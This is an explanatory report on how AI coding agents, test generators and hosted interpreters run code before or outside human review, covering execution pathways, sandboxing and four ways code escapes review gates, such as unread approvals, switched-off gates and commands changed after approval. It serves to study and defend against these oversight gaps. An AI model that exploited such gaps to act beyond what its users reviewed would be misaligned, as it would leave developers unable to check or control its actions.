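# How AI coding assistants, test generators and development agents run code, and where review and approval fall short

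## Running, reviewing and approving code

AI coding assistants use a language model to help people write software. Early ones completed a line or answered a question, and the developer decided what to do with the text. Many current assistants also run scripts and tests, install packages and push changes to shared servers, sometimes taking dozens of actions for one request. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, similarly distinguishes chat assistants, which return text that the user must apply, from agentic tools, which read files, run commands and make changes while the user watches or steps away.

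Software teams already had a well-developed process for checking code at the point where a change joins the shared code. Much AI-written code now passes that point. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. That figure counts code that engineers accepted. Agents also run code that engineers have no chance to accept or refuse, because it finishes its task and disappears before anyone proposes to merge it.

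### From a laptop to production

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. Most teams keep the accepted version on one shared branch, often named "main". A developer edits a copy of the files on their own machine, runs the program there to see whether it works, and saves the edits as a commit. They then push the commit to a separate branch on a server such as GitHub. At this point the code has usually run many times and nobody else has looked at it.

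Next the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another, with a page where colleagues can discuss the work. The page shows the diff, meaning the lines that the change adds, removes or alters.

A push or pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests the code automatically. The service follows the steps in a workflow file written by the team, and runs them on a virtual machine or on the team's own machine. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the change is ready for a colleague's review or for merging once the tests have passed. This order spares reviewers from reading code that does not work, but it also means that a server executes the new code before any reviewer has read it.

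In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change. Google has published a book chapter on its practice, which is stricter than most. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, reviewers comment on the diff, and the author revises it until at least one other engineer marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase must also approve it, as must someone qualified in the style of the programming language, though one person can fill all these roles. Reviewers look for bugs, but Google considers it more important that other engineers will understand the code as the codebase grows. That priority is sensible for code that hundreds of people may read, but it has little relevance to a script that runs once and that nobody reads.

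Branch protection, a server setting described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, lets administrators enforce review by requiring a number of approving reviews and a list of CI checks before anyone merges. GitHub records the diff as it stood when the reviewer approved it, and a team can choose to have the approval lapse if the diff later changes. A skipped check satisfies the requirement just as a successful one does. By default, the rules do not apply to the repository's administrators. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets administrators count an approval from the company's AI reviewer toward the required number.

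After the merge, the new version is deployed to production, the systems that customers use. Teams can put a gate here as well. A gate is any point where a person or a program can stop code from running or being accepted. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a team can store production passwords and keys separately and require approval for their use. A deployment job then cannot read them until a designated reviewer approves the job.

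CI checks protect the shared branch from changes that break the build or the tests, and review protects it from code that is wrong or that only its author understands. Deployment approval protects the production secrets. Code review controls which code enters the shared branch, not which code runs, and none of these safeguards protects the developer's own machine, where the code ran first.

### What a coding agent does

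A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it judges a task done. The model by itself only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it tools, carries out its requests and applies permission rules. Each request, such as to edit a file or run a command, is a tool call.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, the company's command-line agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One request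 can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Bolin notes that the main product is often the code on the user's machine rather than the final message.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working research agent, Ark, whose central loop takes only 18 lines of code. On ten small maintenance tasks, Ark averaged 7.1 tool calls and about 23 seconds. In six of the ten, it listed the files, read some of them, proposed a patch, applied it and ran the tests, in that order. Valente restricted Ark tightly, so it works on a temporary copy of the project, can start the tests only through one fixed command, and needs the user's consent before it applies a patch.

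Agents in everyday use have more freedom than Ark. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that every one in which the model chooses the next step can read, search, edit and execute. One of them, mini-swe-agent, does everything through a single tool, the command line. With Ark's fixed test command, a person has decided in advance which program can start, whereas a model with a command line writes both the program and the command that starts it.

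Even a routine request involves running code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The first and last steps execute code, and both happen before there is a commit to review.

### The user's files and credentials

A local agent, which runs on the developer's own computer, normally has access to the developer's files and credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems). According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on restricting such agents, treats the shell command as the broadest of an agent's powers because an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install software, all with the user's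 privileges. Developers tend to have many privileges, and Gumbley and Ryan argue in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that they need them for their work, so a problem on a developer's machine can spread to production systems.

*Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, from the code-hosting service GitLab, describes unusually concrete limits for the company's own local agents. These agents run without a container (a sealed-off environment). Their file tools can open only files inside the project's repository, and not those the project excludes from version control. Their shell commands have neither restriction, so an agent can use them to open files that its file tools can't, anywhere on the machine. Shell commands can also use the network and read all but three environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit when they start and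 where developers often keep tokens.

Other agents have less access. Their commands may run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials running code can use. Of Rombaut's 13 agents, three ran commands in the user's ordinary shell with no isolation, five used containers, and Codex CLI relied on operating system restrictions. GitHub gives its hosted Copilot cloud agent limited credentials that don't allow it to approve or merge a pull request. When GitHub creates a new branch for the agent, it can push only to that branch. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* gives the rule of thumb that access and credentials apply where the tools run. To work out what an agent can damage, a developer first needs to know whether its commands run on the laptop, on a remote machine or in the cloud.

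Developers have always run unreviewed code on their own machines, including strangers' packages that they never opened, and Gumbley and Ryan say that people recognized these machines as a weak point long before agents. Agents make more of a difference with scripts than with packages. Until recently, the person whose credentials a script used had usually typed it, or at least chosen it and pasted it in. When an agent writes and runs the script, that person may never have seen it.

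### Execution pathways

"The agent ran some code" leaves out most of what one needs to know to judge the risk. An execution pathway is a route by which code comes to run, and it has five parts:

- the author: who wrote the code, whether a developer, an agent or a stranger who published a package
- the trigger: what starts it, such as a tool call, a push or a timer
- the credentials: whose access the code has while it runs
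- the environment: the machine it runs on, and any sandbox around it
- the gate: the first point at which a person or a program can stop it

An agent may run a test it has just written on the developer's laptop, and CI may run the same file on a server a few minutes later. In the local run, the trigger is a tool call, the credentials are the developer's, and the gate is whatever check the harness applies to commands. In the CI run, the author is still the agent, but the trigger is a push, the credentials are the workflow's, and there may be no gate before the run. The same file can be harmless on one pathway and dangerous on the other if only one gives it access to a valuable password.

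When GitHub's own hosted agent opens a pull request or pushes changes, a person must by default click a button before the CI workflows run, because workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this requirement. GitHub's stated reason is that waiting for approval delays feedback on whether the agent's work passes the tests.

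People use "approval" for two different decisions. Command approval lets one proposed command run, while a reviewer's approval of a pull request allows a diff to join the shared code. Granting one does not grant the other, and software can make either decision. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier model checks most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the user. In the older manual mode, the user gets a prompt before each file edit and shell command. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for its editor between approving an edit and accepting the result, and the editor may already have saved an edit by the time the developer looks at it.

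### Four ways past review

There are four ways in which code escapes review.

1. No gate covers the code. Example: an agent runs a short script to reproduce a bug and never saves it.
2. The code runs before the gate. Example: CI runs a branch's new tests before the reviewer opens the pull request.
3. Someone approves the code without examining it. Example: a developer accepts the fortieth command prompt of the day unread.
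4. Someone has switched the gate off. Example: an administrator lets CI run on an agent's pull requests without a person's click.

These are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, a more careful reviewer makes no difference to a script that never reaches review. Such scripts are ordinary by-products of debugging. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote four of them, each 23 to 29 lines long, to reproduce a single bug in the web framework Django. Each script disappeared after it ran, so the agent wrote nearly the same thing again. Besides printing values, one script changed how the test database was set up.

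When code runs before it is reviewed, even an excellent review comes too late to prevent the run, though it can still block the merge. A team that worries about the run has to review the code before it runs or limit what the code can access.

Approval without examination is the hardest failure to detect from outside, because the record looks the same as it would after a proper check. Gumbley and Ryan warn of "approval fatigue", in which developers who face a fast stream of AI output start to trust it without checking. This is their judgement as practitioners, and they give no measurements. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) raises a subtler case, in which a command, or a file it uses, can change between the approval and the run, so that nobody has examined the version that runs.

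People who turn a gate off usually have a reason, often a decent one, such as faster feedback or an urgent repair. Other gates are off from the start. For example, GitHub's branch protection exempts administrators by default.

### A date-parsing bug, step by step

In an invented example, Ana maintains the billing program of a company with an office in Lisbon, where people write the day before the month. The program reads 03/04/2026 on a Lisbon invoice as the fourth of March instead of the third of April. Ana describes the problem to a coding agent on her laptop and goes to a meeting. The agent runs without a sandbox, and its harness is set to screen commands with a classifier instead of asking her to approve them.

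The agent reads the parsing function and runs a 25-line inline script that passes a dozen dates to the function and prints the results. "Inline" means that the script's text is part of the command, so it is never saved to a file. Because Ana's shell starts the script, the script inherits her environment variables, including the password for the team's test database, which it doesn't need.

To learn what the correct output is, the agent installs a second date-parsing package and compares its results with those of the existing parser. It does not add the package to the project's dependencies, since the program will not need it. Then it writes a 14-line test and runs it. The test fails, as it should while the bug is there. The agent edits six lines of the parsing function and runs the whole test suite, which passes. It commits the work, pushes it, which starts CI, and opens a pull request from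 Ana's account.

| What ran | Who wrote it | Who saw it first | What remains in the final diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline script, 25 lines | The agent | The classifier; no person | Nothing |
| Package installation | The agent wrote the command, outside developers the package | The classifier saw the command; nobody on the team saw the package's code | Nothing |
| New test, 14 lines, on the laptop | The agent | The classifier saw the command that started it; no person | The test |
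| Full test suite, including the six edited lines | Colleagues wrote the old tests, the agent the new test and the edit | Colleagues had reviewed the old tests; no person had read the new lines | The new test and the six lines |
| CI run on the pull request | The team wrote the workflow, the agent the new code | No person; the reviewer came after the run | The same 20 lines, with the CI result beside them |

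Ana's colleague receives 20 lines to review. The lines are good and the review may be thorough, but it doesn't cover the script or the package, which both ran with Ana's credentials. In manual mode, Ana would have seen a prompt for each command. She might have read the script, or she might have clicked through the prompt on her way to the meeting.

If the colleague rejects the pull request, the 20 lines stay out of the shared code. But the package is still on Ana's laptop, and the rejection doesn't undo anything else its installation may have done. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, so a user can roll the edits back, but Anthropic says this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

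When Ana comes back, she doesn't see everything the agent did either. Microsoft warns that its editor's list of an agent's changes does not include every change made by commands, scripts and outside tools, and it advises developers to check separately for effects outside the repository. The fullest account is the transcript, the saved log of the agent's actions and their results. Claude Code saves it as a plain text file on the user's machine, so Ana's transcript would still contain the 25 lines, but her reviewer would have no reason to open the folder it is in.

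Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, regard this separation as the main fault. The project's history records what changed, but not which model did the work, which tools it called or whether a person looked at the result. They propose a signed record that ties each agent session to the commit it produced, so that a server could refuse a merge or deployment when the record is missing. This is still a design, and they report no results from using it. They also concede that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, not that the record is complete or true. Without such a record, a reviewer who wants to know how the six lines came about has to ask Ana for the transcript.

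## Code that an assistant runs once and never saves

Ana's agent ran the billing program's parser on a dozen dates to see how it read them, which was quicker and more reliable than tracing the answer through the source code. Programmers have long written throwaway code for checks like this, code that runs once and never becomes part of the project, and agents write a great deal of it. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI programming tools, considers the ability to execute its own code the defining characteristic of a coding agent, because a model that only produces text cannot check that its code works.

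### From text to a running program

An inline script goes through the agent loop like any other tool call, in four steps.

1. The model requests a command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly. The script's text follows in the same command.
2. The harness applies its permission rules and passes the command to a shell on the user's machine.
3. The shell starts the interpreter, which reads the script as input and runs it.
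4. The interpreter exits, and the harness returns whatever the script printed, error messages included, to the model.

The script's text survives only in the transcript, but its effects can last longer. The command-line tool described in Anthropic's *Bash tool* keeps one shell process running between calls, and later commands inherit the working folder, environment variables and files left by earlier ones. A script can also affect other people's computers. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that was automating the messaging service Telegram and needed to know the format of the service's replies. To find out, the agent ran a short script that created a real channel and printed the response, then wrote a parser for that format.

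### Hosted and local interpreters

AI companies also offer interpreters on their own servers. Developers can turn one on in applications they build with a company's model, and the model's scripts then run in the company's container instead of on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* and OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* document two such services, and OpenAI's *Containers* lists the network settings.

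| | Anthropic, hosted | OpenAI, hosted | Shell on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the code can open | Uploaded files and its own output | Uploaded files and its own output | Whatever the user's account can open |
| Network | None | Off, or a list of permitted domains | The machine's own connection |
| What remains | The container, for up to 30 days | Nothing after 20 idle minutes, unless someone downloads it | Every change, until someone undoes it |

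The last column assumes that the user has not added a sandbox.

A hosted script typically runs without anyone approving it first. Anthropic runs every command on its servers and returns the results, so the user's application is notified only after a script has run. But the script works on copies, so a faulty one that deletes every file it can find leaves the originals intact on the user's laptop. A local agent in manual mode asks for approval first, but it can do far more damage if the user approves a script without checking it.

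Hosted interpreters expose the data users give them. OpenAI automatically copies any file in the model's input into the container, and Anthropic retains uploaded files and outputs for up to 30 days. Hosted interpreters can also run code when nobody asked for any. Anthropic's current web search tools filter results with scripts, and the service starts a container for this even if the developer hasn't requested one.

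If the application already has a local shell tool, the model can then run code on two computers. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses them, either choosing the wrong tool or assuming that files on one exist on the other. Claude could therefore run a script on the developer's laptop that would have been harmless in an empty container. Anthropic suggests adding a paragraph to the prompt that explains the difference, which makes the mistake less likely but does not prevent it.

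Most debugging has to happen locally. Ana's agent needed the billing program and its installed packages, and Anthropic's container can't download packages. OpenAI describes the typical uses of its interpreter as data analysis, coding and mathematics, where a model can rewrite and rerun a failing script until it works. Ten failed attempts on a spreadsheet in a container take a little time, but each failed attempt to repair a database can leave unintended changes behind.

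### How HumanEval handled model-written programs

In 2021, to test an early code-writing model called Codex, OpenAI had to run tens of thousands of programs that no person had read. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model, whose name OpenAI later reused for its agent. It also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written to test the model, with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

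The team generated 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 in all, to estimate how often a model would succeed within a given number of attempts. The instructions for *human-eval*, OpenAI's published test code, show a run of that size finishing in about 16 minutes, or about 34 programs a second, which is too fast for anyone to review each program before it runs.

Chen and colleagues considered these programs a security risk because the model had learned from public code, whose intent can be unknown, and because generated code is often wrong. The main model solved only 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt. The team wanted to stop programs from altering the host machine, leaving anything behind on it, opening sensitive resources or sending data out. They thought ordinary containers were too weak because they can share resources with the host, so they chose gVisor, which gives each container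 an emulated version of those resources. They also added firewall rules that blocked every connection except those needed to control the experiment.

OpenAI could not give that infrastructure to everyone who downloaded the test code, so it disabled the line that executes generated programs. To run the benchmark, a user must open the file, which contains a warning to use a robust sandbox, and restore the line by hand. The code also switches off Python functions that delete files or start other programs, though a comment states that this guard is not a security sandbox. Once the user restores the line, all 32,800 programs can run without further approval, and only the sandbox protects the machine.

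Evaluators still run model-written code in sandboxes. The evaluation tool EvalScope requires one for HumanEval, and *SandboxEval* (2025) lets evaluators check whether their test environment is suitable for untrusted model-written code.

OpenAI could easily isolate HumanEval's ten-line functions behind a firewall because they needed nothing from outside. A function that adds up the odd numbers in a list doesn't need a password or a network connection. A debugging script often needs the project's files, its packages and perhaps its database, and it won't work in a sandbox that blocks access to them. This may be why three of the 13 agents in Rombaut's comparison still ran commands in the user's ordinary shell, years after HumanEval.

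### A quarter of one developer's code

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, analyzed 29,260 transcripts from his own coding agents, dating from February to October 2026. The transcripts contain 462,448 tool calls, or about 1,900 a day. The agents wrote 1,364,208 lines of code, of which 351,518 (25.8%) belonged to programs that the agents ran once and never saved.

The count covers lines that agents wrote rather than lines in the finished projects. When an agent creates a file, all its lines count, and they all count again if it rewrites the file. When it edits a file, the lines of new text count. Failed tool calls do not count. Code is throwaway here if the agent passes it directly to an interpreter without saving it.

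That definition is narrow. If an agent saves a script in a temporary folder, runs it once and never returns to it, Monperrus's counter treats the lines as saved. The other 1,012,690 lines therefore include some code that was effectively throwaway, and repeated rewriting inflates that count further. Retyping also inflates the throwaway total. The four near-identical scripts for the Django bug would have added about a hundred lines to it, although a careful programmer would have saved one script and changed it. The quarter fairly describes what these agents typed and ran, but it is not a precise ratio between throwaway and saved code.

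The study also covers only one person's work. Monperrus writes research prototypes, and three quarters of the code is in Python, whose interpreter readily runs a program passed to it as text. In his standing instructions, Monperrus asks the agents for tests and executable checks of their results, which probably encourages them to run more scripts. Claude Code wrote 76.5% of the code lines, so the result depends heavily on one harness. A team that maintains a bank's Java programs could have a much lower share of unsaved code, and Monperrus says the proportions have not been established for industrial teams.

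The transcripts contain private data, so outsiders can't check them. But they can run the same counter on their own transcripts, because it is part of an open-source package that Monperrus presents in *Reproducible agent trajectory*.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions by real users, provides a rough check on Monperrus's figure. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. The agents rewrote the rest or the users discarded it, so about two-fifths of the code disappeared before a reviewer could see it in a pull request. This does not confirm Monperrus's figure, because the lost code includes drafts that may never have run, but it suggests that the large gap between what agents write and what teams review extends beyond one researcher's work.

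The output of code an agent runs also influences the code it saves. In the Claude Code sessions, Monperrus looked for distinctive numbers and names that first appeared in the output of a program the agent ran and later in a saved edit. This was true of 11.6% of the edits, which made up 27.9% of the edited lines. When Monperrus compared each session with the output of an unrelated one, only 0.12% of edits matched, so coincidence explains very little of the overlap. The programs include tests and compilers as well as inline scripts. A reviewer sees the value in the diff but not the run that produced it. If a script queried the wrong database, the number it returned may still look reasonable in the pull request.

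### Edits that are also programs

Agents use throwaway programs to change files as well as to answer questions. A harness may offer an edit tool that takes a file's location, the old text and the new text. The model can get the same result by writing a short script that opens the file, replaces the text and saves it. The diff is identical either way, but in the second case the agent has run a program to produce it.

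*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, who work at the cloud company Nebius, collected 143,209 transcripts of agents attempting tasks from real repositories and wrote a parser that sorts tool calls into categories such as reading, editing and testing. On a common set of 110 Python tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a generic command-line harness, made 72.1% of its recognized edits through inline Python scripts. For two other models, the researchers compared the generic harness with the one provided by each model's maker.

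| Model and harness | Edit tool | Text sent to a file by a shell command | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, generic | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |

The remaining edits used other methods. Opus 4.7 made few script edits to begin with, and almost none in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 began using the edit tool regularly in Codex but still made more than half its edits by script. The share of script edits therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a figure for one combination is a poor guide to another. The 72.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for Codex users, because the comparison of harnesses does not include that model.

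Badertdinov and Golubev checked the parser on 500 tool calls, using labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. It matched 82.4% of the labels for the type of action, but only 68.8% of those for whether a change created, edited or deleted something. They did not separately check how well it recognizes the method of editing. Errors of this size could easily explain the difference between 69.0% and 72.1%, but are much less likely to explain the difference between 4.6% and 69.0%.

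An edit tool gives the harness the location and the new text before anything changes, so the harness can show the user a diff or refuse to edit a file outside the project. To do the same for a script, the harness has to determine in advance what the script will change. In GitLab's local agents, for example, the restriction to files inside the repository applies to edits made with the file tools but not to those made by a script.

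Newer models may also pack more into each step. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task in the generic harness, compared with 24.4 for GPT-5.4. Someone following along would have about half as many commands to read, but more of the edits would be small programs.

Some of the 351,518 lines that Monperrus counted as throwaway code were probably scripts that edited project files, because the count includes any script piped to an interpreter, whatever it does. The text those scripts inserted would have reached the project. The effect is unlikely to be large, because most of the corpus comes from Claude Code, which rarely used scripts to edit files in the benchmark.

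### The objection that developers always did this

Programmers ran scratch code long before agents existed, and nobody insisted on reviewing it. Monperrus makes this historical point, citing research on exploratory programming, in which people write code to find out what code does. One can argue that an agent's inline script continues the same practice, so a team that never worried about its programmers' scratch scripts has no reason to worry about an agent's.

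The old practice was tolerable for reasons, however. The author understood the script, ran few of them and watched the result.

The assumption that developers understand the code they run has weakened most clearly. In *The best code is the one you shift+delete*, a developer describes tracking down a customer's problem with the database RavenDB. The model wrote code to chart how the customer's indexes had changed. The developer looked at the chart, asked for another, and eventually found that several versions of one application were overwriting each other's indexes. The developer never read any of the code and deleted it all afterward.

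This was a sensible way to work because the developer understood the question well enough to judge the answers, and could have written the code without the model, though it would have been a chore. But checking the chart would not reveal whether the script had also changed the data. Many people have also pasted in commands that they only half understood, but they usually knew which of their databases held real customer data. An agent's prompt may not contain that fact.

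The second premise, that people run little scratch code, fails for heavy users. Monperrus's agents wrote an average of about 1,450 throwaway lines a day, more than most people would want to type, in addition to 4,200 saved lines. There is no matching figure for people working by hand, so the exact increase is unknown. Even if agents' scripts are no more dangerous than people's, running more of them raises the chance of an accident. If, for illustration, one script in 10,000 does serious damage, a developer who runs five a day, or 1,200 in 240 working days, has about an 11% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9999^1,200). At 50 a day, which would match Monperrus's average if each script were 29 lines long, the chance is about 70%. Someone who asks an agent for a script twice a week still runs roughly as much scratch code as programmers always have.

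Whether anyone watches the result depends on how people use the agent. The RavenDB developer looked at every chart before asking for the next, but Ana was in a meeting, and the output went back to the model. This is good for finding bugs, because the model can read the error from a failed script and try again. But a person who sees the error also has a reason to stop and consider what the script did before it failed. An agent that retries automatically may run three more versions before anyone does so. A script's output also contains only what the script prints, so neither a person nor a model will learn of a side effect from it unless the script reports one.

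Unreviewed scratch code is normal, and reviewing all of it would be absurd. Skipping review is most reasonable when a developer runs a few scripts and looks at each result. It is harder to justify when agents work unattended all day with the same passwords, because the developer is no longer there to judge the results. Running the code in a container with no network access and only copies of files makes the developer's absence matter less, since the container's protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the script.

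Agents have one advantage over people here. Monperrus observes that a developer who tries out a command before writing code leaves no trace of it, whereas an agent leaves a transcript. If a table went missing from Ana's test database next week and she had kept the transcript, she could search it for the script that removed the table.

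## Generated tests and the tools that run them

Ana's agent threw away its inline script, but it put the 14-line test in the pull request, where a colleague could read it. By then the test had run three times, twice on her laptop and once in CI. Software that writes tests nearly always runs them before review, because running a test is the only way to find out whether it is any good. Most of the tests it runs are never shown to a reviewer.

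A unit test calls one small piece of a program with chosen inputs and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, for example that a date parser reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April. Writing hundreds of unit tests is tedious, and researchers were automating the work long before language models could do it.

### Why a generator has to run its tests

Reading a test rarely shows whether it passes or which lines of the program it reaches, so test generators write tests and run them in a loop.

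1. Propose a candidate test.
2. Run it against the program.
3. Measure the result: whether the test crashed, whether it passed, which lines it reached.
4. Keep the candidate, change it or discard it, then start again.

Berg, Krodinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation* that the tests must run no matter which method generates them. The methods differ mainly in where the candidate tests come from.

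Some tools generate tests at random. The Randoop manual (2024) describes a Java test generator that picks a method, chooses arguments from values that earlier tests computed, and runs the call. If the result breaks a general rule, such as that every object equals itself, Randoop reports a likely bug. If the call is invalid, Randoop discards the test. Otherwise, it turns the observed result into an assertion. One of the manual's examples asserts that an empty set does not contain the number 100, because that was the result when Randoop ran the code. Since the expected value comes from the run, there is no finished test to review beforehand. According to the manual, a typical programmer will only ever look at the few tests that fail.

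EvoSuite, for Java, and Pynguin, for Python, search more deliberately. Gruber, Scharnböck and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* that both borrow from biological evolution. The tool starts with a set of tests and scores them, usually by coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that they reach. It then alters and combines the better ones to make new tests. It runs every test it generates, including those it later discards.

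Both tools also use mutation testing to choose assertions. They make copies of the program with small deliberate bugs, called mutants, and rerun the tests to see which assertions fail. In the tutorial in Pynguin's *Quickstart*, Pynguin makes 13 mutants of a six-line function that classifies triangles and ends up with three tests. Those mutants are harmless, but every mutant is a version of the program that no person wrote or read. If the program deletes old files, a mutant could reverse the condition that decides which files are old and delete the new ones instead.

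Language models propose whole tests at once, often in the style of the project's existing ones. Some tools also have the model revise its tests in a loop. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (Haratian, Akar and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TestForge, in which a model writes tests, runs them, and revises them based on the failures and the lines of code the tests didn't cover. A coding agent can do all this without a special tool.

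Many early model-written tests could not run, so they could not delete anything. In a trial by Haratian and colleagues, 63% of the tests written by GPT-4o, now an old model, failed to compile, whereas only 2% of EvoSuite's failed to run. Tools that return compiler errors to the model for correction make the tests more useful but remove this accidental protection.

### 32,531 attempts at Meta

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, give enough figures to calculate how many generated tests their tool discards. The tool, TestGen-LLM, added tests to existing test files for the Instagram and Facebook apps in late 2023. To be accepted, a generated test had to build, pass on its first run, pass on all five runs, and reach at least one line that no existing test reached.

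The tool discarded every test that failed on its first run, even though some of these failures may have revealed real bugs. It could not automatically tell whether a failure came from a bug in the app or a mistake in the assertion, and the latter was more likely.

| | Facebook | Instagram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to generate a test | 8,996 | 23,535 | 32,531 |
| Passed every filter | 490 | 831 | 1,321 |
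| Discarded | 8,506 | 22,704 | 31,210 |
| Success rate | 5.4% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

About 24 of every 25 attempts failed. Meta sent its engineers 339 proposed changes, each containing one test, and they accepted 196, or 58%. Meta reports an acceptance rate of 73%, which appears to leave out changes that nobody reviewed or that the company withdrew.

The totals do not show exactly how many tests ran, because they combine tests that failed to build with tests that failed later. At a minimum, the 1,321 successful tests ran five times each, and 982 of them never became a change for an engineer to review. If tests from Meta's models had failed to compile as often as GPT-4o's did for Haratian and colleagues, about 12,000 tests would have run, and the 339 that engineers received would be less than 3% of them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the models and programming languages differ.

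The paper's headline figures are much higher, but according to its body text they count test classes, which are groups of tests. At least one new test built in 75% of classes, passed reliably in 57% and increased coverage in 25%. The abstract applies these percentages to individual tests, which must be wrong, since the same experiment found a success rate of about 4% per test, so the 75% doesn't measure how many tests ran.

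The engineers caught problems that the filters missed. They rejected one test because it contained no assertion, only a call to an unfinished function and a comment saying that an assertion should follow. The test had passed the coverage filter because it executed new lines. The rejection kept a useless test out of the codebase, but the test had already run at least five times.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that TestGen-LLM is still in use at Meta and regularly updated. TestGen-LLM's tests pass when the tool creates them and guard against future mistakes. The paper describes a different kind, the "catching" test, which is meant to pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed change. A failure suggests that the change broke something. The test and the change cannot be added to the shared code together, because the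 test would fail. Engineers either fix the change or discard the test.

In the more successful of Meta's two methods, a model reads the change with its title and summary and lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, the system creates a mutant of the old code, generates a test that distinguishes the mutant from the original, and runs that test on the proposed change. The process runs overnight on changes that another program has flagged as risky.

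Becker and colleagues compared several methods on 22,126 generated tests. Of these, 231 (about 1%) passed on the old version and failed on the new one, though the rate was 6.4% for the method just described. Many of those failures were false alarms, because a change is supposed to alter behavior. In September and October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious failures. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production.

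The engineer receives a message describing what changed, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, with a question about whether the change was intended. The engineer reads the test only if the answer is no. This is a sensible use of people's time, since dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes at most, but even a test that finds something may go unread. Reading 22,126 tests to find 231 worth a second look would be impractical, so protection has to come from the environment where the tests run, as it did with HumanEval.

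### What else runs when a test runs

Most of the code that a test executes is outside the test itself. One of TestGen-LLM's tests reached 1,326 lines of Instagram's code that the existing tests had missed, while six of the 17 tests in the same batch each covered only one new line. A reviewer could not have guessed this difference from the length of the tests.

Ana's 14-line test calls the date parser and compares the results with the correct dates. Suppose the billing program is written in Python. The test first imports the parsing module, which makes Python run that module's top-level code. Normally that code only defines functions, but it may also read a settings file or connect to a database. The parsing module imports other modules, which import more, and Python runs the top-level code in all of them too.

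The test framework also runs fixtures, which are pieces of code that prepare for a test or clean up after it. One of Ana's colleagues wrote a fixture that empties the invoice table and loads three sample invoices, so that every test starts from the same state. It takes the database address from an environment variable. This is usually what the team wants, but if Ana had pointed the variable at the production database that morning to look into a complaint and forgotten to change it back, the fixture would delete real invoices, even though the 14 lines about dates that her reviewer sees are harmless.

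The test may also contact other systems. Code that takes a payment or sends an email will do so during a test unless someone has replaced the real service with a stand-in. Diffblue, which sells a Java test generator called Cover, warns that data loss is likely if a test calls, for example, a web application's delete method while the program has live credentials.

Test generators run the same kinds of code as developers who write tests by hand, but they run far more of it and use stranger inputs. Cover runs the user's code thousands of times. One test in Pynguin's tutorial passes an empty object and a missing value to the triangle function, which expects the lengths of three sides. Such inputs are good at exposing bugs but can be disastrous when the code changes things. Diffblue gives the example of a method that deletes a folder and everything in it. A person testing that method would create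 a temporary folder first, but a generator could supply the user's home folder.

The dangerous method may still run after a user tells the generator to avoid it. According to Randoop's manual, this can happen when a permitted method calls the excluded one. In Ana's program, a user might exclude the function that sends invoices and forget that the function that closes an account also sends one.

### Sandboxes, warnings and separate processes

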